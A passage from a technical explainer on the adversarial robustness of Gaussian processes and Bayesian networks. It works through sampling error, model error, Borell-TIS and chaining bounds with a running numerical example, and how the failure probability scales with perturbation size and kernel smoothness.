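Missed failures make the estimate too low, and drawing more functions narrows its confidence interval without correcting the bias. Suppose φ = 4.8% and a search finds 80% of the functions that fail. The estimate then settles at 3.8%. After 10,000 draws, its 95% interval would run from about 3.5% to 4.2%, which excludes the correct value.

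A search that stops slightly short of the worst point can miss many failures. In the running example, 4.0% of functions drop by more than 0.2 at x' = 1.1, but only 2.1% do so at x' = 1.09. An optimiser that stopped at 1.09, nine tenths of the way to the right-hand edge, would miss almost half of those failures. The grid should therefore include the edges of T, and an attack should be allowed to use the whole of ε.

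To test for search error, one can take a few hundred draws that passed and search them again with a finer grid or more starting points. If some now fail, the first estimate was too low. If none do, this is reassuring but not proof, since both searches may have missed the same failures.

Many verifiers, by contrast, compute limits on the output that are wider than its true range, so they fail to prove that some robust networks are robust. Counting these networks as failures biases the estimate of φ upwards. Running an attack and such a verifier on the same draws therefore gives lower and upper bounds on the fraction of sampled networks that fail. If the attack breaks 3% of the networks and the verifier proves 94% robust, that fraction is between 3% and 6%. The only other error in the estimate of φ is the Monte Carlo error.

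### Model error

Sampling estimates φ under the distribution the functions are drawn from. The right distribution depends on what φ is used for. If a product draws its networks from a dropout posterior, that posterior is by definition the correct one for describing the product. It may still be a poor approximation to the Bayesian posterior, which may itself be a poor guide to the real relationship between input and output, and drawing more functions fixes neither problem.

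The BNN experiments illustrate the first gap. Dropout, variational inference and HMC gave different robustness probabilities for the same task, and taking 10,000 draws from each would only have made the estimates of those differences more precise. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout may underestimate the model's uncertainty. HMC makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, so it is the best reference of the three, although a finite chain may not explore the posterior fully.

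A GP's posterior is exact for a given kernel, so the main risk is a poor choice of kernel. The algorithms of Do and colleagues set the length-scale and other kernel parameters right after loading the data, then keep them fixed for every draw. The resulting φ does not account for uncertainty about these values, and a wrong length-scale can change φ a great deal. Drawing the length-scale from its own posterior before drawing each function would account for uncertainty about the length-scale, but not for the possibility that the whole family of kernels is wrong.

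### Bounds for a fixed unknown function

A frequentist approach instead treats the true function f as fixed but unknown, and the randomness comes from the measurement noise. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2026) contrasts frequentist bounds, which hold over repeated sampling of the data, with Bayesian intervals, which assume that f is drawn from the Gaussian process prior.

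Teutsch and colleagues prove bounds of this kind. For a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%, they construct an error band η(x) such that

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ η(x) for every x at once,

where m is the usual GP mean. Their bounds cover several types of noise, including some that are far from normal. To make a bound hold at every input, they prove it on a grid and use the continuity of the kernel to extend it to the points in between. Nobody has to evaluate anything on this grid. For noise without heavy tails, only the logarithm of its size enters the bound, and the logarithm of 10¹⁵ is just 35.

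The band also gives a robustness guarantee, because the change in f between x* and x' is at most |m(x') − m(x*)| + η(x*) + η(x'). If this bound is below δ for every x' in T, then f is robust at the stated confidence level.

In exchange, the method requires a known limit B on the function's RKHS norm. This norm measures how large and wiggly a function is relative to the kernel. In the running example, the smoothest function through the observation f(0) = 1 is the posterior mean, with a norm of 1. Since this observation has no noise, a standard inequality bounds the change between x = 1 and x = 1.1 without any probability:

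|f(1) − f(1.1)| ≤ 0.060 + √(B² − 1) · 0.0795

The posterior mean and standard deviation of the difference are 0.060 and 0.0795. With B = 2 the limit is 0.198, so no such function can change by more than 0.2 there or anywhere else in T. With B = 3 the limit is 0.285, and some functions reach it. Whether a function can change by more than 0.2 therefore depends on whether 2 or 3 is the right value of B, which we can't determine from the single observation.

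The posterior still gives φ = 4.8% in both cases. This does not contradict the norm bound, and neither result can be used to check the other, because they describe different functions. The posterior describes typical draws from the prior that fit the data, while the norm bound covers every function in a smoother class. Functions drawn from this GP have an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1, so no finite B includes them.

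The inequality above bounds the difference between two outputs directly. A general error band is much less useful for robustness because it bounds the errors at x* and x' separately. With B = 2, adding the two bounds gives a limit of about 2.9 instead of 0.198. The errors at nearby inputs are almost equal and mostly cancel in the difference, as the posterior uncertainties do, but the band doesn't account for this.

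Uniform bounds don't remove model error either. Teutsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like kernel regression generally, is limited by the possibility that the kernel or the value of B is wrong. Liu and Kok mention work that tries to reduce the dependence on these choices. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe added a term for a misspecified model, and Capone, Lederer and Hirche derived bounds that hold for a range of kernel parameters. Someone estimating φ can take a similar precaution by repeating the calculation for every length-scale that fits the data reasonably well and reporting the highest result.

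## How can the failure probability of a Gaussian process be bounded?

Sampling can miss failures between the tested inputs, so it cannot prove that a failure probability is small. A certified bound must cover every input in T. Cardelli and colleagues derive one from two results about the largest value of a GP. The Borell-TIS inequality limits how likely the largest value is to exceed its average by a given amount, and Dudley's entropy integral limits that average. The bound is valid but can be very loose. In the running example, it is uninformative until δ exceeds 1.41, although only 4.0% of functions drop by more than 0.2.

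### Deriving the bound

A function drops by more than δ somewhere in T exactly when its largest drop over T is more than δ. The signed failure probability is therefore a statement about a single random number:

φ_drop = P(sup [f(x*) − f(x)] > δ)

Here sup, the supremum, is the largest value over all x in T (or the limit that the values approach, if none is largest).

Next, split the drop into its posterior mean, μ(x) = m(x*) − m(x), and a random part D(x), which is a GP with mean zero. The largest value of a sum is never more than the sum of the largest values. If μ_max is the largest mean drop in T, then

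φ_drop ≤ P(sup D(x) > δ − μ_max)

This step makes the bound looser when the largest mean drop and the largest random drop occur at different inputs.

The Borell-TIS inequality now applies to D. Let E be the expected value of sup D(x), and let ξ be the largest variance of D(x) in T. For any u greater than E,

P(sup D(x) > u) ≤ exp(−(u − E)² / 2ξ)

Above E, the largest of infinitely many normal variables therefore satisfies the same exponential bound as one normal variable with variance ξ. The size of T affects the result only through E and ξ. (The preprint's appendix omits the minus sign. This is clearly a slip, because the right-hand side could then never be less than 1, and the main theorem includes the sign.)

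There is usually no formula for E, which is why Dudley's integral is needed. It uses a distance between inputs that depends on the GP:

s(x, x') = the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x') under the posterior

Let N(z) be the smallest number of balls of radius z, in this distance, that together cover T, and let s_max be the largest distance between two inputs in T. Then

E ≤ 12 ∫ √(ln N(z)) dz, with z running from 0 to s_max/2

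The proof uses a technique called chaining, which reaches each input through a series of steps from a single starting point to a coarse grid, then to successively finer grids. If each of N possible steps has a standard deviation of at most z, the largest has an expected value of at most z√(2 ln N). Adding these bounds over all the grids gives an integral of this form.

In both the main theorem and the slides by Cardelli and colleagues, the integral ends at s_max/2, while in the appendix it continues to s_max. In the running example, the shorter range gives the same value, because a single ball of radius 0.0795 around x* covers T and larger radii therefore add ln 1 = 0 to the integral.

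The last step is to count the balls. Suppose the GP distance is at most κ times the ordinary distance, so that s(x, x') ≤ κ‖x − x'‖. Any cube with a diagonal of z/κ then fits inside a ball of radius z. If T is a cube with sides of length 2ε in d dimensions, covering it takes at most 1 + 2εκ√d/z small cubes along each side, so

N(z) ≤ (1 + 2εκ√d / z)^d

Putting everything together gives the theorem:

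φ_drop ≤ exp(−η² / 2ξ)

η = δ − μ_max − 12 ∫ √(d · ln(1 + 2εκ√d / z)) dz, with z running from 0 to s_max/2

The theorem applies only if η is positive, which means δ must exceed the largest mean drop plus the integral term, also called the "entropy term".

### The running example

For x* = 1 and T = [0.9, 1.1], we can compute every constant by hand except the integral, which needs a short numerical computation.

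| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| μ_max | Largest drop in the posterior mean | 0.060 |
| ξ | Largest variance of the change from x* | 0.0063 |
| s_max | Largest standard deviation of the change between two inputs in T | 0.158 |
| κ | Limit on the GP distance per unit of ordinary distance | 1 |
| Entropy term | Dudley's limit on the expected supremum | 1.35 |

The value κ = 1 comes from the prior. Under the prior, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − exp(−(x − x')²/2)), which is at most (x − x')². Conditioning on data can only lower this variance, so the same κ is valid for the posterior.

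The theorem therefore applies only when δ > 0.060 + 1.35 = 1.41. At δ = 0.2, η is −1.21 and the theorem gives no bound. This condition is easy to overlook because the formula squares η, so substituting −1.21 still gives a failure probability, about 10⁻⁵⁰, when the correct figure is 4.0%.

The entropy term causes nearly all of the trouble. Functions drawn from this posterior are almost straight over T, so the largest random drop is close to 0.1 times the size of the random part of the slope. Its expected value is 0.063, and Dudley's limit of 1.35 is about 21 times as large. Replacing the limit with the correct value gives a bound that works at δ = 0.2, though it is still far from tight:

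| δ | Actual φ_drop | Borell-TIS with the correct E | Full theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 63% | No bound |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 9% | No bound |
| 1.5 | Below 10⁻⁶⁰ | Below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 53% |
| 1.7 | Below 10⁻⁶⁰ | Below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.13% |

The full theorem gives 0.13% at δ = 1.7, whereas the actual probability is already that low at δ = 0.3.

Better constants would not help much. Calculating κ from the posterior lowers it to 0.80 and lowers the starting point from 1.41 to 1.35. Even with the exact number of balls at every radius, the entropy term would still be 1.02. Most of the excess comes from the factor of 12, which must be large enough for every GP and is far too large for one whose functions are nearly straight lines. For δ = 0.2, the theorem gives a bound only if ε is below about 0.014, a seventh of the perturbation size in the example.

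### Several outputs

For a GP with n outputs, Cardelli and colleagues measure the change by adding up the absolute changes in all the outputs. If the total exceeds some level, at least one output must change by more than 1/n of that level. (Their proof says "for all" outputs at this point, but it needs "for some", which is what the next line uses.) Applying the single-output argument to each output and adding the probabilities gives

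φ ≤ 2 Σ exp(−ηᵢ² / 2ξᵢ)

ηᵢ = (δ − μ_max)/n − (entropy term for output i)

The sum is over the n outputs, and every ηᵢ must be positive. μ_max is now the largest total absolute change in the mean. The factor of 2 appears because φ includes rises as well as drops.

Because of this factor, the bound on φ in the running example, which has one output, falls below 100% only when δ exceeds 1.50. More outputs loosen the bound because each one gets only 1/n of the threshold but keeps its full entropy term. If ten outputs all behaved like the one in the example, δ would have to exceed 14, although it would then limit the total change across all ten.

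### Computing the constants safely

In the running example, the largest mean drop is at the edge of T, but in larger problems an ordinary optimiser might miss it. Underestimating μ_max, ξ, κ or s_max would invalidate the bound, so each needs a guaranteed upper limit.

To bound the mean, the method writes each kernel value k(x, xᵢ) as a function ψ of a simpler quantity q, then bounds ψ above and below with straight lines. For the squared exponential kernel, q is a scaled squared distance and ψ is exp(−q). Where ψ is convex, a tangent lies below it, and a line joining two of its points lies above it between those points. Where ψ is concave, the tangent lies above and the joining line below. If ψ is convex over part of T and concave over another part, the method combines the bounds from each part.

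The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values. To bound it from below, the method uses the lower line for kernel values with positive weights and the upper line for those with negative weights. The result is a weighted sum of the quantities q. For the squared exponential kernel, this sum is a quadratic with a separate term for each coordinate, so the method can find its exact minimum over T.

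In the running example, the posterior mean is exp(−q) with q = x²/2, and q runs from 0.405 to 0.605. The tangent at the midpoint is 0.6035 × (1.505 − q). Its minimum over T is 0.5432, while the mean's actual minimum is 0.5461. The mean is therefore guaranteed to drop by at most 0.0634, slightly more than the actual drop of 0.0605.

Branch and bound can narrow this gap. It splits T into smaller regions, computes new lines for each one, and discards any region that cannot contain the minimum. Splitting the example at x = 1 gives a lower limit of 0.6058 on the left half. The mean reaches 0.5461 elsewhere, so the method discards the left half. On the right half, the lower limit rises to 0.5453, which reduces the limit on the mean drop to 0.0612.

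For the variance ξ, Cardelli and colleagues found a convex relaxation more efficient. They treat the kernel values as extra variables, which makes the objective a convex quadratic. The equations that tie these variables to x are not convex, so Cardelli and colleagues replace the equations with looser constraints that every input and its true kernel values still satisfy. A standard solver can then find the exact optimum of the relaxed problem. Because the relaxed problem also allows kernel values that no input could produce, its optimum may overestimate ξ but cannot underestimate it.

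The preprint has a more serious error in its bound on s_max. The distance between two inputs is at most the sum of their distances from x*, each of which is at most √ξ, so s_max ≤ 2√ξ. The appendix has 2ξ instead, which is twice a variance rather than twice a standard deviation. In the running example, 2√ξ is 0.159 and the correct s_max is 0.158, but 2ξ is only 0.013. Using 2ξ would shrink the entropy term from 1.35 to about 0.16, and the theorem would appear to work from δ = 0.22. The incorrect bound is too small whenever √ξ is below one half, which includes most cases where anyone would hope to prove robustness.

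For a GP with n training points, computing bounds on the mean once takes time proportional to n, or to n times the number of layers if the kernel corresponds to a deep network. The variance problem has n + d + 1 variables, and computing limits on κ and s_max takes constant time. Branch and bound can take time exponential in the number of input dimensions, but it can stop early if a looser bound is good enough.

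The same approach works for the rational quadratic, linear, periodic and half-integer Matérn kernels, though the periodic kernel requires optimising each term separately, which gives looser bounds. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Gaussian Processes* (2020), a University of Oxford thesis, extends the framework to the robustness of decisions.

### Experiments

Cardelli and colleagues compared their bounds with sampling on a regression problem. They attribute the looser bound at (3, 3) to the GP's higher variance there, which also makes the limits on the constants less precise. As expected, the bound on drops was always below the bound on changes in either direction.

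The paper's plots show informative bounds for δ below 0.2, which seems surprising after the running example. The main difference is how much data the GP has. For a square with sides of 0.2, the theorem can give a bound at δ = 0.2 only if the change in the function's value between any two inputs in the square has a standard deviation below about 0.018. A GP trained on 128 points from a smooth function could meet this condition, but the running example has one observation and its largest standard deviation is 0.158. However, if the code behind the plots used 2ξ as the limit on s_max, the plotted bounds could be too low.

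Their second study used the MNIST digits. The GP had a ReLU kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network with ReLU activations. They trained it as a regression model on the class labels. Test accuracy ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. For most of the analysis, they used a kernel with two hidden layers and trained on 1,000 images.

Each perturbation changed only one patch of an image, to limit the number of input dimensions. SIFT, an image-processing method, picked out up to five prominent patches in each of three randomly selected test images, for a total of 14. The set T contained every image that differed from the original only within one patch, by at most ε per pixel. The resulting plots show the bound on the probability that the output for the correct class drops by more than δ.

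At ε = 0.05, most of the patches had similar bounds. At ε = 0.15, the bound almost doubled for some patches and barely changed for others. This also changed the ranking of the patches. In the first image, for example, patches 2 and 5 swapped places. The magnitude that SIFT gives each patch showed no clear relationship with the bound. Cardelli and colleagues concluded that attacks and defences should not rely too heavily on such measures of importance, and that robustness tests should cover several perturbation sizes.

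These conclusions rest on only three images. Also, a higher upper bound for one patch does not prove that its actual failure probability is higher, because its bound may be looser than another patch's.

### Can high variance reveal an attack?

Some defences reject inputs on which the model is unusually uncertain. To study when this might work, Cardelli and colleagues used their variance optimiser to find the image in T with the highest variance, then divided that variance by the variance at the original image. If this ratio is close to 1, the model is not much more uncertain on any perturbed image in T than on the original, so a variance threshold cannot separate perturbed images from the original.

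They calculated the ratio for the most prominent patch of each image, with ε = 0.15, 1 to 10 layers and 100 to 2,000 training images. The ratio rose steadily with the number of training images, so more data made the GP relatively more certain about natural images than about perturbed ones. But it fell quickly as they added layers, then levelled off. They suggest this could explain why such defences have had mixed results with complex networks.

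The ratio also varied between images. In the slides by Cardelli and colleagues, the highest values are about 2.2 for the first image, 1.16 for the second and 1.5 for the third. A ratio of 1.16 means that even at the most uncertain image in T, the standard deviation is only 8% higher than at the original image. Even a high ratio does not guarantee that the defence will work, because an attacker can look for an adversarial example with low variance. Cardelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks of this kind fooled uncertainty-based detectors.

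Patches with higher ratios also tended to have higher failure bounds. Some connection is expected, since both depend on the posterior variance. Actual attacks would be needed to show whether the ratio predicts which images are vulnerable to them.

### Tighter chaining bounds

Cardelli and colleagues call the bounds "tight" in the preprint's abstract but not in the published one. The entropy term is the bounds' main weakness, so the obvious way to improve them is to limit the expected supremum more tightly.

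Liu and Kok work with a more refined form of chaining due to Michel Talagrand. It approximates each input x by a point π₁(x) from a set of at most 4 points, then by π₂(x) from at most 16, then by π₃(x) from at most 256, and so on, starting from a single point π₀. Let S be the largest value, over all inputs x, of

Σ 2^(n/2) · s(πₙ(x), πₙ₋₁(x)), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

The expected supremum is then at most a constant times S. Textbook proofs can give a very large constant, such as exp(9/2), which is about 90. Liu and Kok reduce it to about 2.15 by capping the probability bound from the proof at 1 and integrating it numerically.

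With evenly spaced points in the running example, S is about 0.13 and the expected supremum is at most 0.28, compared with a limit of 1.35 from Dudley's integral. Borell-TIS then bounds the failure probability for δ above 0.34 instead of 1.41, but still gives no bound at δ = 0.2.

Liu and Kok calculate distances from the kernel alone, without the posterior. The resulting bound is still valid for the random part D, because conditioning on data cannot increase its variance, but in the example it rises from 0.28 to 0.35. Calculating the mean drop still requires the posterior.

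The bound also has a refinement for the squared exponential kernel that replaces s with a smaller distance s', but its proof appears to contain an error. The proof relies on the inequality s(a, c)² ≤ s'(a, b)² + s'(b, c)², which fails for a variance and length-scale of 1 and inputs a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, where the left side is 1.73 and the right side is 0.88. The general bound and the smaller constant don't depend on this inequality.

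Other recent work uses the same tools to study how errors grow or shrink, where exact constants matter less. In *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) apply Borell-TIS repeatedly to show that a controlled system very probably stays within a limited region. They then use chaining to bound the reward lost while the algorithm learns. Their kernel only has to be bounded and Hölder continuous, meaning its values change by at most a constant times a power of the distance between inputs. An earlier result they cite needed a kernel that could be differentiated four times. This suggests that chaining can also handle GPs with much rougher functions.

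*Robust Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference via Sampling-Based Adaptive Active Learning (SALE)* (Li, 2026) assumes finite entropy integrals for both the function and its derivatives. One lemma combines Dudley's integral with Borell-TIS but leaves a universal constant unspecified. This is enough for a convergence rate, but a certificate for a particular δ requires the constant's value. De Palma and colleagues combine these two results for random networks. They first fix the output at the test input, then bound the probability that the output reaches zero, which is the decision boundary, somewhere nearby.

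### Sampling the median instead

*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) avoids Dudley's integral by estimating the median of the largest value from samples. It then uses a variant of Borell-TIS to bound the probability of values far above that median. The method's main application is choosing experiments on physical systems, such as machines, without exceeding safety limits. Strict safety requirements depend on very rare events, whose probabilities take many samples to estimate directly. Estimating the median takes fewer because half of all draws fall on each side of it.

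A standard version of the inequality shows how well this can work. If M is the median of the largest drop, including the mean part, then for δ above M,

φ_drop ≤ 1 − Φ((δ − M)/√ξ)

In the running example, M is about 0.070 and √ξ is 0.0795. At δ = 0.2, the bound on the failure probability is 5.2%, close to the actual 4.0%. Keeping the mean inside the supremum also avoids loosening the bound by separating the two.

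A thousand draws are enough to estimate M to within about 0.005 with 95% confidence, and using the upper end of that range raises the bound to 5.9%. The advantage over plain sampling is greatest when failures are rare. At δ = 0.5, the same thousand draws give a bound of about 5 in 100 million, while plain sampling that found no failures in a thousand draws could only show that the probability is below about 0.3%.

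The drawback is that the guarantee becomes partly statistical, holding with a stated confidence over the random draws. The 2024 paper evaluates the GP on a finite set of points, so its guarantee covers only those points. A search over the whole of T could cover the points in between, but if the search missed the largest drops, M would be too low, and so would the bound.

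## How does the failure probability change with the size of the perturbation?

For a fixed number of input dimensions, halving the perturbation size ε can lower the failure probability by a factor of several thousand or by less than a third, depending on how smooth the kernel makes the sampled functions. A smooth function is nearly straight over a short interval, so the change in its output shrinks in proportion to ε. A rough function fluctuates over even the shortest intervals, so its output changes much more than a straight line would.

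### The slope of a sampled function

Near the test input, a smooth function changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

f(x* + t) − f(x*) ≈ t · f′(x*)

With one input dimension, the largest change within ε of x* is therefore about ε times the size of the slope. The function fails if this is more than δ, so

φ ≈ P(|f′(x*)| > δ/ε)

This replaces a question about infinitely many inputs with a question about one random number, the slope at x*. For a GP, that number is normal. The slope is the limit of (f(x* + t) − f(x*))/t as t goes to zero. Each of these ratios is a combination of two jointly normal values, and a limit of normal variables is normal too. Jeong and Strang (2025), in *On the Local Structure and Approximation Stability of Block Isotropic Gaussian Fields*, set out this argument together with a formula for the covariance of the slopes at two inputs:

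Cov(f′(x), f′(x')) = ∂²k(x, x') / ∂x ∂x'

The slope exists in the mean-square sense if the mean is differentiable and the derivative of the kernel k, taken once with respect to each input, exists and is finite when x = x'. Mean-square here means that the average squared error of the ratios above goes to zero. For a posterior, the covariance c replaces k, and the mean slope is the derivative of the posterior mean.

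In the running example, the posterior mean is exp(−x²/2), whose derivative at x* = 1 is −exp(−1/2) = −0.607. Differentiating the posterior covariance gives a slope variance of 1 − exp(−1) = 0.632, or a standard deviation of 0.795. (Apart from the minus sign, these are also the mean and standard deviation of f(1) itself. That is a coincidence of choosing x* = 1.)

With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a function fails if its slope is steeper than 2 in either direction. The probability of a slope below −2 (1.75 standard deviations below the mean) is 3.98%. The probability of a slope above +2 (3.28 standard deviations above the mean) is 0.05%. The rule therefore gives φ ≈ 4.0%. At ε = 0.2 the threshold for steepness falls to 1, and φ rises to 33%. At ε = 0.05 the threshold is 4, and φ is 0.001%.

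### Which norm goes with which perturbation

With several inputs, the slope becomes a gradient, a vector with one slope for each input. The attacker's best small perturbation depends on how the limit ε is measured. Take a function of two inputs with gradient (3, −4) and let ε be 0.1:

| Limit on the perturbation | Best perturbation | Change in output | Size of the gradient that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
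| Each input moves by at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | Sum of absolute slopes, 7 |
| Straight-line distance is at most 0.1 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | Euclidean length, 5 |
| Absolute movements add up to at most 0.1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | Largest absolute slope, 4 |

If δ is 0.6, this function fails under the limit in the top row and passes under the other two.

The last column measures the gradient in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. If the ℓp norm limits the perturbation, the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives this pairing from Hölder's inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the ℓp norm of one times the ℓq norm of the other. The best perturbation makes the two sides equal. The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues is the max-norm case.

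For a GP with any number of inputs, the gradient rule is therefore

φ ≈ P(dual norm of ∇f(x*) > δ/ε)

where ∇f(x*) is the gradient of a sampled function at x*. Using the wrong norm can change the answer a great deal. If an attacker can move every pixel by ε, the Euclidean length of the gradient understates the possible damage unless only one slope is nonzero.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the same rule for fixed networks, but for the increase in the loss (the training error measure) rather than for a probability. An attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. They note that the dual norm appears only because the attacker adapts the perturbation to the gradient.

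### Why the probability falls so quickly

The probability that a normal variable with standard deviation σ exceeds a high level u falls roughly like exp(−u²/2σ²). In the gradient rule the level is δ/ε, so

φ falls roughly like exp(−c δ²/ε²), with c = 1/(2σ²)

In one dimension, σ is the standard deviation of the slope, so c is 0.79 in the running example. With more inputs, the slope in each allowed direction is normally distributed, and σ is the largest standard deviation of these slopes over all perturbations of size 1. The Borell-TIS inequality gives the same exponential form for the dual norm.

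Halving ε multiplies the exponent by four. In the running example, going from ε = 0.2 to 0.1 lowers φ by a factor of 8, and going from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers it by a factor of about 4,000. Someone who measured φ at the two larger sizes and assumed it kept falling by the same factor would predict 0.5% at ε = 0.05, which is 500 times too high. Assuming a constant factor is also dangerous when extrapolating to larger perturbations, because a very low φ at one size is little guide to its value at twice that size.

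The mean slope also matters, especially when ε is large. Suppose the slope has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.3 at one test input, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at another. When δ/ε is 1, the failure probability is 95% at the first input and 32% at the second. When δ/ε is 3, it drops to about 3 in 10 million at the first input but is still 0.27% at the second, because nearly every function has a moderate slope at the first input, while a few have a steep one at the second. A ranking of inputs by robustness can therefore reverse when ε changes. The ranking of the MNIST patches did so in the experiments by Cardelli and colleagues, although those experiments ranked upper bounds on the probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

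The certified bound has the same exponential rate for smooth kernels. As ε shrinks, the largest variance ξ shrinks like ε², and both the mean drop and the entropy term shrink like ε. Subtracting these two terms from δ eventually leaves almost all of it, and the bound behaves like exp(−δ²/2ξ). In the running example, this happens only at very small ε. At ε = 0.01, the theorem gives a bound of about 10⁻¹², while the actual probability is near 10⁻¹³⁰. Both are far below any risk that could be reliably estimated with the model, so the bound's looseness doesn't matter in practice at that ε.

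### Where the gradient rule goes wrong

The rule treats each function as a straight line across T. In the running example, the curvature of a sampled function at x* = 1 (its second derivative) has mean zero and standard deviation √3, and is independent of the slope. At a distance t from x*, the curvature shifts the output by t²/2 times its value. The standard deviation of this shift is about 0.035 at t = 0.2, 0.009 at t = 0.1 and 0.002 at t = 0.05.

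Curvature has the same sign on both sides of x*, whereas the slope raises the output on one side and lowers it on the other. At one end of T the two therefore push in the same direction, and an attacker would choose that end. The largest change is about

ε · |slope| + (ε²/2) · |curvature|

which can only be larger than the gradient rule assumes. The joint distribution of the outputs at x* and at both ends of T takes the curvature into account and gives these figures for δ = 0.2:

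| ε | Gradient rule | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.0010% | 0.0012% |

With δ fixed, the rule misses about a sixth of the failures at every perturbation size. Its absolute error falls as ε shrinks, but the missing share stays about the same because two effects almost cancel. Halving ε quarters the contribution from curvature, but it also moves failures further into the tail of the normal distribution, where a small extra contribution raises the failure probability by a larger proportion. If δ shrinks along with ε, the rule becomes accurate. At δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, it still gives 4.0%, compared with 4.1% when curvature is included.

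An error of a sixth doesn't matter for seeing how φ scales, but the rule underestimates φ here, so it can't serve as a certified bound. The rule can also be completely wrong at a test input where the functions are flat. One example is f(x) = wx² at x* = 0, with w drawn from a standard normal distribution. Every sampled function has zero slope there, so the rule gives φ = 0 for any ε. But each function changes by |w|ε² at the edge of T. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a function fails whenever |w| is above 0.4, which has probability 69%.

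A perturbation that is large relative to the length-scale causes a different problem, because a sampled function can reverse direction within that distance. Under the prior in the running example, the gradient rule gives a standard deviation of 3 for the change over a distance of 3. The actual standard deviation is 1.41, and it cannot exceed √2 at any distance, because distant outputs are nearly independent draws with variance 1.

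Jeong and Strang study the next step up, a quadratic approximation that includes curvature. They work with functions that compare two items, such as preferences, and change sign when the items swap places. For these functions, they show that the approximation error is a GP with mean zero and give a formula for its variance, which makes the error at a given input easy to bound. Their bound for a whole region is the largest of the bounds at individual inputs, so it only limits the probability of a large error at any one input chosen in advance. This is weaker than limiting the probability of a large error anywhere in the region, which a proof about φ would need.

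Experiments on trained networks give some evidence that slopes matter most in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms could dominate for finite perturbations, but their experiments on image classifiers strongly suggested that the first-order term was larger. Penalising large gradients during training also helped against iterative attacks, which take many small steps and so don't depend on the function being linear. These were fixed networks, trained in the usual way or against attacks, so the results don't show how well the rule works for functions drawn from a posterior.

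### Rough functions

The gradient rule doesn't apply to some common GPs because their sample paths have no gradient. The simplest is Brownian motion, the GP on x ≥ 0 with mean zero and kernel k(x, x') = min(x, x'). Every path starts at 0, and its change over a distance t is normal with variance t and independent of the earlier path.

If f is a Brownian path, f(x + t) − f(x) has variance t, so the ratio (f(x + t) − f(x))/t has variance t/t² = 1/t, which grows without limit as t shrinks. The path is continuous but has no slope anywhere, and zooming in only reveals more fluctuations.

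Even so, the failure probability has an exact formula. Let x* be 0 and T be the interval from 0 to ε, and count a failure if the path rises above δ anywhere in T. Any path that ends above δ must have reached δ at some point. From the moment that a path first reaches δ, it is as likely to end above that level as below it, because its later movements are symmetric. So exactly half of the paths that reach δ end above it, and

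P(path rises above δ somewhere in T) = 2 · P(f(ε) > δ) = 2(1 − Φ(δ/√ε))

With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this probability is 53%. Halving ε to 0.05 lowers it only to 37%. The table compares these values with the smooth running example. The last column also includes falls of more than δ, as φ does.

| ε | Running example | Brownian motion, rises only | Brownian motion, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
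| 0.2 | 40% | 65% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 53% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 0.0012% | 37% | 73% |
| 0.01 | About 10⁻¹³⁰ | 4.6% | 9.1% |

The probability of a rise is down to 0.001% at an ε of about 0.002 for the Brownian path, and is roughly that low at an ε of 0.05 for the smooth functions.

The formula falls roughly like exp(−δ²/2ε), with ε where the smooth rate has ε², so halving ε doubles the exponent instead of quadrupling it. Fractional Brownian motion is a family of GPs in which the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x') grows like the distance raised to some power H. Its largest change over an interval of length ε has the same distribution as ε^H times its largest change over an interval of length 1, so its failure probability falls roughly like exp(−c δ²/ε^(2H)). Ordinary Brownian motion has H = 1/2, and H = 1 gives the smooth rate.

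Brownian motion also shows that testing only the edge of T can miss many failures. At ε = 0.1, the path is above δ somewhere in T with probability 53%, but it is above δ at the right-hand end with probability only 26%, because half of the failing paths have dropped back below δ by then. In the smooth example, testing both ends finds practically every failure.

### The kernel decides the scaling

In practice, the choice between standard kernels often determines whether a model is smooth or rough. The exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x'|/ℓ), is the roughest of the half-integer Matérn kernels. Like the squared exponential, it gives every output a variance of 1 under the prior, and its length-scale has a similar meaning. But over short distances its functions behave like Brownian motion. With ℓ = 1, the output at a single input 0.05 away from x* differs from f(x*) by more than 0.2 with probability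 52%. Under the squared exponential kernel with the same length-scale, the probability is 0.006%.

The training data may not determine which kernel is right. If the training inputs are 0.5 apart, they show how strongly outputs are correlated at distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on. Two kernels can give nearly the same correlations at those distances but imply different behaviour over a distance of 0.05. The adversary perturbs inputs by the shorter distance, where the model's behaviour depends mainly on the kernel, not the measurements. Measurement noise makes the choice of kernel harder, because different readings at nearby inputs could come from a rough function or from a smooth one observed with noise.

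Pairs of training inputs about ε apart would help test the assumption of smoothness, provided the noise is small compared with δ. Without such pairs, a very low φ from a smooth kernel comes largely from that assumption. Reporting φ under at least one rougher kernel as well would be more honest.

The ReLU kernel that Cardelli and colleagues used for MNIST has a finite mixed derivative at any ordinary image, so its sampled functions have gradients and the exponential rate with ε² applies to them. These functions are less smooth than those sampled from the squared exponential kernel, because their second derivative has infinite variance.

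### Sensitivity to the length-scale

Even when the kernel family is right, its length-scale can be wrong. Under the prior with a squared exponential kernel, the slope has a standard deviation of 1/ℓ, so the gradient rule becomes

φ ≈ 2(1 − Φ(ℓδ/ε))

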